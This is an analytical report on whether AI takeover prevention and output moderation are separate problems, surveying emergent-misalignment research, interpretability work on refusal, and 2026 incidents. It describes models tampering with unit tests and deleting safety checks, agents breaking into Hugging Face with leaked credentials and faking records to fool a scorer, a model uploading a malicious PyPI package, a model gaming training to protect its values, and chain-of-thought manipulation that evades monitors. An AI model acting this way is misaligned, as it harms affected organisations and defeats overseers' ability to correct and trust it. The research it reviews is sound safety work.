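The toxic persona feature was also strongly active during one kind of jailbreak, in which a user tells the model to play a character. One internal feature therefore seems to contribute both to misuse and to unprompted malice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment training in four open models strengthened features related to jailbreak characters, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in aligned models, and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. The team also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories of villains and domination.

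This is the best evidence that the two problems are connected, but the connection is loose. Strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did increase falsehoods. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

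### Models that cheat

Reward hacking, as when the cleaning robot switches off its cameras to avoid seeing a mess, is a better stand-in for takeover. Wang and colleagues studied two models that had learned to cheat at programming. One was GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of cheating on unit tests, which automatically check whether code works. The other was a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat on its own during reinforcement learning, because its grader didn't detect changes to the tests. By the end, it was cheating about 80% of the time.

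Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment questions. A developer who tested only for malicious answers would have passed them.

The researchers then asked questions that required tools the models didn't have, to see whether the models would confidently answer anyway. In another test, the models could remove safety oversight that got in the way of their task, for example by deleting safety checks to make a program more efficient. Both cheating models did worse on these tests than similar models that hadn't learned to cheat. The cheating GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training data ended, though the cheating o3-mini didn't.

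This is fairly strong evidence that a model can give acceptable answers and still undermine the people in charge of it. The scenarios were artificial, and removing a check to speed up a program is far from seizing power. But the behaviour is relevant to takeover, which would also require a system to get past human oversight.

Despite the clean score, the toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in its honest counterpart. Steering the original model with this feature made it sabotage oversight and invent facts more often, but did not increase its false claims about missing tools. Another feature, most active in conversations where one character deceives another, was among the most effective at producing those false claims.

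*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 study from Anthropic, found a similar gap. A model trained on coding tasks from the company's own training process learned to cheat on them, then attempted sabotage in unrelated work. After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in agent tasks. If there were only one problem, repairing it in chat should have repaired it everywhere. However, more varied safety training did help, so the same method could treat both problems if the examples covered both settings.

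Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to cheat. This fits the result with the computer security class, where the same insecure code did not harm the model's general conduct when the user had permitted it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports, however, that fine-tuning on synthetic documents does not protect a model against misalignment from reward hacking.

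*ClawSafety* (2026), which tests agents, starts from the hypothesis that safety in chat doesn't fully carry over to agent tasks. It cites a 2026 study of agents by Plaut. In that study, the effects of safety training persisted through later training for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness conflicted in different ways in chat and in agent tasks. Some safety training may therefore carry over, but a good safety score in chat is poor evidence of how an agent will behave.

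### Recognising harm, refusing it and producing it

Other researchers have looked inside models for the mechanisms behind output moderation. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether harmfulness and refusal are the same thing internally, as one might assume if a model refuses a request because it represents the request as harmful. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

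They recorded each model's internal activity at two points, at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, which includes some formatting marks after the request. At each point they calculated the average activity for harmful requests that the model refused, and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then gave any new request a score:

*s* = cos(*h*, *μ*₁) − cos(*h*, *μ*₂)

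Here *h* is the activity for the new request, *μ*₁ is the average activity for refused harmful requests and *μ*₂ is the average for accepted harmless ones. The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A positive score means the new request looks more like the refused harmful group.

The model's mistakes are the informative cases, because its decision to accept or refuse doesn't match whether the request is harmful. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model later accepted still mostly resembled the harmful group, and harmless requests that it later refused resembled the harmless group. By the end of the prompt, this had reversed, and the scores followed the model's decision.

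Zhao and colleagues then used steering to check whether the two directions do different things. They took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked the model whether each could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while strengthening the refusal direction left it at no.

They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal representation of harm. A model jailbroken this way still represents a request as harmful but complies anyway. This may help explain why such models don't become malicious in general, since the training seems mostly to have disabled refusals and changed little else.

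Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, worked more like neurologists studying brain injuries. They deleted small sets of parameters and observed which abilities the model lost. To choose the parameters, they gave each one a score:

*I* = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

*W* is the parameter's value, and *L* is the loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to a given harmful answer. The score estimates the effect of setting the parameter to zero. A strongly negative score means that the harmful answer would become less likely, so the parameter was helping to produce it. Orgad and colleagues deleted the parameters with the most negative scores, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks. This removed about one parameter in every 100,000 or 200,000.

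In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three main models tested, deleting selected parameters reduced the average harmfulness of answers under a jailbreak from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting parameters chosen using only answers about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. This supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim that different kinds of harmful output have common causes. At least in these models, much of output moderation deals with a single mechanism.

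Within output moderation, Orgad and colleagues found a double dissociation between producing harmful answers and refusing to give them. Deleting the parameters for harmful answers left the model able to refuse, and it refused more often. Deleting a different set cut Llama's refusal rate from 85% to 6%, and it produced harmful answers fluently. But the first deletion also made Llama refuse 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%, and label about a third of harmless requests as harmful.

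### Two mechanisms or one?

Orgad and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment. They identified parameters that contributed to the misalignment in a model trained on one kind of bad advice, such as bad medical advice. They then deleted those parameters from a fresh model before training it on the same kind of advice. The new model still learned to give the bad advice, but it became much less misaligned on other subjects. In most cases this also worked when the new model was trained on a different kind of bad advice, such as bad tips for extreme sports.

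Deleting the parameters for harmful answers to harmful requests, however, did not reduce emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the two are distinct problems. This is the most direct evidence from inside a model that they are separate, because the same operation on the same models worked against one failure and not the other. But it is a negative result from three models with at most 32 billion parameters. The researchers also point out that they find parameters a behaviour needs, not everything that produces it, so the two behaviours could share many other mechanisms.

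That would also reconcile their finding with the toxic persona. A feature is a pattern of activity that many parameters help to create, so two behaviours can involve the same feature and still depend on different critical parameters.

Confusing terminology makes the evidence for a single problem look stronger than it is. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained models to stop refusing requests on one subject, then checked their refusals on others. When a Mistral model stopped refusing most requests in a category called "safety", it also refused fewer biased requests (down from 96.5% to 39.5%) and fewer cybersecurity requests (down from 67% to 10%). When they targeted cybersecurity instead, refusals of biased requests hardly changed.

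Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals. The term usually means that a model begins to volunteer malicious answers to harmless questions, which they didn't test. Their result shows that the subjects of output moderation are connected to one another, some more closely than others, but it isn't evidence about takeover.

### How solid is the effect?

The early evidence for emergent misalignment had some weaknesses. One *Nature* referee pointed out that eight questions are very few. On 48 further questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most about 3% of the time. Betley and colleagues responded by reporting much higher rates for GPT-4.1 and citing other teams that had found rates of up to 40% in open models. The effect exists, but its size depends heavily on the model, the training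 data and the wording of the questions.

Emergent misalignment may also be rare in ordinary training. Most datasets that produce it are artificial. Wang and colleagues tried real human mistakes, including vulnerable code from public repositories and wrong answers to maths problems. Some models became misaligned, but they also became incoherent, and once the team set an upper limit on incoherence, misaligned answers fell below 1%. With artificial data, bad examples had to make up about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code before misaligned answers appeared. However, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad.

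How easily developers can repair the damage is less certain. Wang and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated the misaligned answers. Good health advice worked nearly as well. Rao and colleagues at first found an even faster recovery, after only 40 examples of good financial advice, and the model then seemed to resist further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem, so that a model looks repaired until a certain context triggers the misalignment.

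These objections weaken the claim that misalignment is easy to create or remove, but they give little reason to treat misalignment and output moderation as one problem. Even Rao and colleagues, who were among the more sceptical, found that answers to harmful requests stayed much the same.

### Does teaching refusal help?

If output moderation and takeover prevention were one problem, training a model to refuse harmful requests should make it harder to misalign. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary models with helpful-only ones, which had little or no such training. Refusal training made no meaningful difference when they fine-tuned both versions of GPT-4o on bad advice, but when they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one.

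They suggest that a model's starting habits matter more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. If it seldom produces malicious answers, the reward has little malicious behavior to strengthen. This is plausible, but the protection isn't dependable. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that the direction of the effect under reinforcement learning depends on the design of the training environment, so safety training may help in one setting and do harm in another.

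Refusal training isn't the cause of emergent misalignment either. Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a base model, which had never been trained to act as an assistant. The model answered everything with code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task, which makes the exact rates hard to compare with the others.

So neither hypothesis is right in its simple form. A developer can use the same kinds of training against both problems and can monitor some of the same internal features for signs of either. But the failures occur under different conditions. Refusals can break down when a user tries to defeat them. The misaligned models misbehaved with users who had asked for nothing harmful, and the cheating models misbehaved when their task gave them a reason to get around a check. A test for one of these failures can easily miss the others, so a company that wants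 to know whether an agent will respect its oversight has to test the agent at work, even if the same model refuses to write slurs.

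## Which harms fit both categories or neither?

The two-way split can also serve as a way of sorting harms. A good sorting scheme has a place for every item, and only one. If a library had just two shelves, "novels" and "books in French", a French novel would belong on both and a German cookbook on neither. Eight cases can show whether takeover prevention and output moderation make better shelves:

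- A chatbot writes a racial slur.
- Someone uses an image generator to make a sexual deepfake of a colleague.
- A companion chatbot, sold as a friend or partner, encourages a lonely user to harm himself.
- A chatbot helps someone towards a biological weapon.
- In July 2026, OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- During training, Claude Mythos 5.2 gives the answer it expects to be rewarded for instead of the one it believes, apparently to protect its honesty.
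- A lending program rejects more applicants of one race than of another with similar finances.
- Journalism slowly declines as people put their questions to chatbots instead of visiting news sites.

The break-in and the training episode are particular events. The rest are general kinds of harm, and the last is partly a forecast.

### Slurs, deepfakes and companions

The slur is easy to classify as an output moderation problem. The harm is in the words, as it was when Grok praised Hitler, and a filter or better training could prevent most of it.

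Deepfakes are a moderation problem rather than a takeover risk, but moderating the model has limited effect. A model can't check whether the person depicted consented, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home can do so without filters. Much of the work therefore falls to the platforms where people post the images.

The companion chatbot is a little harder to classify. A filter could catch a message that recommends suicide. It would probably miss a chatbot that agreed every night that the user's friends didn't care about him, because each message could follow the rules. The problem then is the model's tendency to please, and fixing it means changing how the model treats people, which is alignment work. The case still has nothing to do with takeover. It fits somewhat awkwardly under output moderation, because moderating outputs one at a time may not help.

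### Help towards a weapon

Helping someone build a biological weapon seems similar to takeover in scale, because an attack could kill a great many people. It differs from takeover in that the AI system would only be doing what a person asked and would gain no power from it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from Anthropic's latest tests for this danger. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of them said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the submitted work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't reached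 its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what score would have met it.

The main defence inside the product is a filter. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, and organisations that need the full model can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. The two versions share the same dispositions, so the defence depends almost entirely on who is asking and what the model is allowed to answer.

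Whether this case fits one category or both depends on the basis for the split. People who divide harms by severity, as Semafor did, group weapons with takeover, while people who divide by mechanism group them with slurs, because in both cases a model produces something it shouldn't. If takeover prevention means keeping AI systems under human control, weapons belong with slurs. But then output moderation includes one of the gravest dangers in AI safety, and the split doesn't separate serious problems from trivial ones, although people on both sides often use it that way.

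### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The July break-in began while OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the target programs, the flag can't be retrieved that way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did next. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote it with one from Redwood Research.

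OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they all installed software from the same internal repository, and an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could leave messages there in directory names. About 1,200 agents ended up using this message board. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. From reading a paper on ExploitGym, they believed that a scorer would look through their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, but OpenAI had no such check and would have given them full marks if they had handed in their flags.

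They turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records of other agents' attempts, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next morning it uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose unrelated files. Another agent was running its own code on the company's machines by the afternoon, and about 700 agents joined in.

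METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and recorded every motive they expressed. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help their fellow agents. The investigators concluded that the main motive was to understand the scorer, and that stealing answer keys mattered less. The counts are rough, because the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do the sorting and didn't have time to check it in detail. The same model also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. (The other 95% or so were a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.)

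The agents had certainly escaped control. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, although the agents seem to have wanted to deceive the scorer more than any person.

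It is harder to say whether the agents were seeking power. Their goal was a good mark. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. But 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials, and by 13 July the group had administrator credentials for OpenAI's repository. This looks like instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek means that serve almost any goal. People who fear a takeover don't think an AI system would have to want power for its own sake.

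So the break-in half fits. The agents escaped human control, but the power they gained was over computers, not people.

### Claude's incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases with even less sign of ambition. In each, Claude was working alone on a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's database.

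Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the episode was a simulation. To test whether that belief was driving its actions, the investigators restarted the model at various points and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic attributes these incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Because Anthropic was investigating its own models and had at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, METR's independent investigation should be a useful check.

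A misconfiguration can't explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The remedies also cross the line between the two categories. In these tests, an ordinary output moderation tool would have done better against a loss of control than a tool made for that purpose. The developers had switched off their filters for hacking requests. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. A newer monitor, designed to read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme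 recklessness, would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled the monitor too.

### Lying to stay honest

*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes the training episode, which involved no break-in and no offensive words. It calls the model by its other name, Fable 5.2. The model was working on a problem whose published answer it knew was wrong. It suspected that the answer key contained the same mistake, in which case the right answer would score worse than the wrong one.

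Training strengthens whatever tendencies lead to a high score. If a model scores lower for answering honestly, its honesty may weaken. According to passages of Anthropic's test report quoted by Mowshowitz, Mythos 5.2 reasoned that it could avoid this by giving the expected answer. It then appeared to dismiss the thought, but gave that answer anyway. Anthropic didn't judge the episode misaligned and saw no broader pattern of self-preservation, but it built a new test of whether its models protect their goals from training.

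A moderator would see only a wrong answer to an exercise here. The episode matters to people who worry about takeover because developers correct a model through training, and a model that chooses its answers to control how training changes it could resist correction. A model could also use the same reasoning to protect dishonesty or cruelty. N8 Programs calls cases like this "sparks of scheming", meaning pieces of the reasoning a scheming model would need that are not yet joined into a plan. Even that term may be too strong for one episode, since the model could have given the expected answer just to get the marks.

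Takeover prevention is the closest category for the episode, but even that may not fit. Nobody was harmed, and the model's motive, if its reasoning is a fair guide to it, was one its developers would approve of.

### Harms without a bad answer or a rogue machine

Suppose a lending program considers 1,000 applicants from each of two racial groups with similar finances, and approves 700 from one group and 500 from the other. The harm is visible only in the totals, so a filter that checked each decision separately would find nothing to block. The program isn't scheming either. It may be predicting repayment from past records, exactly as the bank asked, and those records may reflect decades of unequal treatment.

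If correcting a rejection counts as output moderation because a rejection is an "output", then so does correcting a driverless car's steering, which is an output in the same sense. Output moderation would then mean every kind of AI safety except preventing a takeover, and the split would cover all cases only because one category included everything the other left out.

The decline of journalism is even further from either category. Suppose a reader asks a chatbot about a local election and gets an accurate, polite summary of a newspaper's report. She doesn't visit the newspaper's site, so the paper earns nothing from her. If enough readers do the same, the paper lays off reporters, and eventually there is less reporting for anyone, including the chatbot, to summarise. This can happen even if every answer is good, nobody misuses the system and it has no hidden aims.

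How far this will go is uncertain, since newspapers might sell their work to AI companies or find other income. But neither better refusals nor better control of AI agents would prevent it.

### Can small harms add up to an existential one?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) disputes the view that lending bias and failing newspapers are lesser matters that a scheme concerned with the worst outcomes can leave out.

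On the conventional view, which she calls *decisive*, an AI system, usually a superintelligence, causes an existential catastrophe in one sudden, overwhelming event. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the term for a single event that would be "the decisive moment of human history". On the alternative view, existential risk can be *accumulative*. Smaller harms that don't look existential, and that people usually call ethical or social, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

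This differs from a long list of misfortunes because there is a threshold past which a society may be unable to recover. Suppose a country's newspapers, courts and elections each help to repair the others. The country can survive the failure of any one of them. If a court becomes corrupt, for example, reporters expose it and voters choose a government that reforms it. But if the newspapers fail, corruption in the courts is harder to discover, and once the newspapers and courts have both failed, a rigged election may be impossible to correct, even if it is no larger a failure than the first.

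Ord's view and Kasirzadeh's are closer than they seem. A follower of Ord could say that the accumulated damage only makes a society fragile, and that the decisive event is the one that finally breaks it. The disagreement would then be partly about what to call the catastrophe. It would still matter in practice, because anyone who watches only for the final event will ignore the years when prevention was easiest.

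The accumulative view is also easy to abuse, since almost any social problem could be the first step towards collapse. Societies have absorbed much bias and bad information without collapsing, so anyone who calls a particular harm existential ought to say where the threshold is and why recovery would be impossible beyond it. Nobody can do this with much confidence for the decline of journalism. But because such a collapse is possible, existential risk does not require a takeover. Humanity could permanently lose its prospects through harms that AI ethics has studied for years.

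### Four questions in one

The split fails as a classification because it combines four separate questions. This diagnosis is original to this report.

1. Could the harm be catastrophic, or is it more limited?
2. Does it start with a person who wants to cause harm, or with the model's own behaviour?
3. Does the remedy act on the model's output or on its disposition?
4. Is the harm happening now, or do people expect it in the future?

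"Takeover prevention" suggests a catastrophic future harm that starts with the model and calls for changing the model's disposition. "Output moderation" suggests a limited, present harm that starts with a person and calls for controlling the output. The two labels therefore differ on severity, timing, origin and remedy. Two options for each give 16 possible combinations, but the labels describe only two of them.

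| Case | Severity | Source | Remedy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial slur | Limited | Person or model | Output | Present |
| Sexual deepfake | Limited | Person | Output | Present |
| Companion chatbot and self-harm | Limited | Model | Both | Present |
| Help towards a biological weapon | Catastrophic | Person | Output | Help now, attack later |
| Hugging Face break-in | Limited so far | Model | Both | Present |
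| Training episode | None yet | Model | Disposition | Future |
| Discriminatory lending | Limited | Neither | Neither | Present |
| Decline of journalism | Possibly catastrophic | Neither | Neither | Begins now, worsens later |

"Limited" here means only that the harm falls short of a catastrophe. It includes harms as serious as a death that a chatbot encouraged.

The deepfake and the slur that a user deliberately provoked both match output moderation on all four questions. Help with weapons differs from them mainly in severity, which is why people disagree about where it belongs. The break-in has the same source as a takeover would, but like the slur, it has already happened. No case matches takeover prevention exactly, because no takeover has happened.

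The split misplaces some of the most dangerous harms, including biological weapons and agents that attack real companies, so it isn't much use for deciding what to guard against, even if it handles the common cases. A defender might reply that bundling several questions together is often harmless. The word "bird" is useful because feathers, wings and eggs nearly always occur together, and perhaps the four answers usually do too. Eight cases can't rule this out, particularly as several were included because they are difficult, and a count of everyday complaints about chatbots might turn up little except slurs and deepfakes.

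Another possible reply is that the split was meant only to sort work, which needn't line up with harms. This accounts for the training episode, since research on such behaviour can count as takeover prevention before anything has gone wrong, but not for the filters for hacking requests, which would have done both jobs, or for the people who audit lending software, who do neither.

The four questions also have gaps. For both lending bias and the decline of journalism, the answer to two of the questions was "neither", because the causes lie in old records, business models and the habits of millions of people, and the remedies have to start there too. Adding a third answer to two of the questions would increase the number of combinations from 16 to 36.

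## How do companies, governments and laws divide the work?

Some companies divide their teams roughly into takeover prevention and output moderation, but governments and lawmakers more often separate severe harms from ordinary ones. They group a chatbot's help with a biological weapon with takeover, and either put bias in the other group or leave it out. This suggests that takeover prevention and output moderation aren't the natural parts of AI safety, since institutions would probably assign them separately if they were.

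### Company teams

Anthropic divides the work fairly clearly. Its Safeguards team does the work of a trust and safety department, such as writing usage rules, building filters and looking for abuse. An alignment science team studies whether models have goals or habits that nobody intended. A Frontier Red Team tests for dangerous abilities, for example in hacking and biology. The red team's results matter to both other teams, because a model that can break into a server might do so at a criminal's request or because of a goal nobody intended.

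Google DeepMind divided the work differently. In 2024 its AGI Safety and Alignment team described itself as the company's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk. The team's work included testing for dangerous capabilities. A different team worked on the safety of Gemini, the company's chatbot.

OpenAI created a separate team for preventing AI takeover, the superalignment team, in 2023 and dissolved it the next year. By September 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, was explaining to reporters why a new model had fallen short on alignment.

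The companies also disagree about persuasion. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, originally covered models that could change people's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion out of the framework and left it to the Model Spec and the usage policies, which in effect made it a matter of output moderation. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, which is much the same ability, to its own policy on severe risks.

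### What a system card tests

Test reports are better evidence of how a company divides safety work than team names are, because they show what the company checks before a release. Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviews, has five main chapters of safety tests.

| Chapter | Subjects include | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | Biological weapons, autonomy, overall risk from misalignment | Preventing catastrophes, including takeover |
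| Cyber | Skill at hacking | Preventing misuse |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Responses to harmful requests | Output moderation |
| Agentic safety | Propaganda campaigns, prompt injection | Preventing misuse, AI security |
| Alignment | Reward hacking, sandbox escapes, honesty, protecting goals from training | Takeover prevention |

Only the chapters on safeguards and alignment fit the two-way split reasonably well. Anthropic's September card for the previous version lists its tests of "bias and integrity" under safeguards, along with those of users' wellbeing and compliance with the usage policy. Anthropic therefore treats bias as part of output moderation, at least in its testing.

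The two kinds of safety work overlap most clearly in the chapter on the Responsible Scaling Policy, where Anthropic considers both weapons and misalignment in deciding whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be low. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed, but objected to its decision that the model hadn't reached a further threshold for autonomy. He cited an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3.

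The alignment chapter includes the tests closest to takeover. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine a program. In most of them, a model had to get out to finish its task. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic admits that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

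Anthropic's overall alignment score for Mythos 5 also counted cooperation with misuse, so a model that became more willing to help fraudsters would score as less aligned even if it was no more deceptive than before.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also includes both kinds of test, and the results are mixed. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol and produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment warnings in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it was much better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that developers read to see what a model is doing. With reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed instructions to alter that reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

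These results would have pleased someone responsible only for output moderation, or someone who counted misalignment warnings, but they would have worried anyone who had to monitor Astra at work. Takeover prevention therefore includes at least two jobs, making a model behave well and being able to tell when it doesn't, and one can improve while the other gets worse.

### Three products that OpenAI held back

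In 2026 OpenAI delayed or stopped three products for different reasons. In March it made a decision about output, indefinitely halting an "adult mode" for sexually explicit conversations. It said it wanted to study how intimate chats with AI affect users and society, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report.

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. It also paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. The decision doesn't fit clearly into either half of the split, since the same skills would help a criminal or an AI agent trying to escape.

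In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex the following month. The reason this time was misalignment. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free Press Journal) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

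People who fear a takeover worry about these habits. But Jain explained the decision by saying that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. Any customer who hires an agent would also want both, whatever they think about superintelligence. The decision shows that misalignment can stop a release, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI treats takeover as a separate problem from product quality.

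### Britain's institute drops bias

When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the remit was very broad. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four early priorities for testing:

- abilities that criminals or terrorists could use, for instance in hacking or biology;
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy;
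- the strength of a system's safeguards and security;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

The UK government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

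Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, its chair, also said the institute had focused on security from the start.

Before the 2023 summit on AI safety, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* said that other international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with bias, discrimination and misinformation. But that paper was about the summit's agenda. The institute's founding document listed biased outputs among the things the institute would test. Matt Clifford, who had helped to prepare the summit, also told a House of Commons committee that he thought unacceptable bias was a safety risk.

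So Kyle was wrong about the written remit. He may have been closer to the truth about the institute's daily work, because the 2023 document said only that early tests would "likely" cover the four subjects. It doesn't show how many people ever worked on bias.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from its own institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

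Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) gave a partial answer in a letter to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme that supports new ways of reducing discrimination. So somebody in government was still responsible for bias. But the institute had technical staff who could test the most advanced models before their release, and a programme that supports outside projects isn't an obvious substitute for that.

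### What the renamed institute does

Despite the word "security" in its name, the AI Security Institute covers both chatbot behaviour and rogue AI. Its *Our Research Agenda* lists six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

The criminal misuse team does straightforward output moderation. With other parts of government, it wrote requests for technical help with crime, such as how to run an embezzlement scheme without the auditors noticing. It reworded these to make a large set and gave them to various models. Another model graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. Many substantial answers would suggest that a developer's refusal training was weak, and the institute tells developers about such gaps. It acknowledges that these tests covered only single text requests and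 measured only whether the model complied.

The autonomous systems team works on takeover prevention. It built 50 tasks to test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model has to smuggle out a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained program) while doing a legitimate job and avoiding detection by another model.

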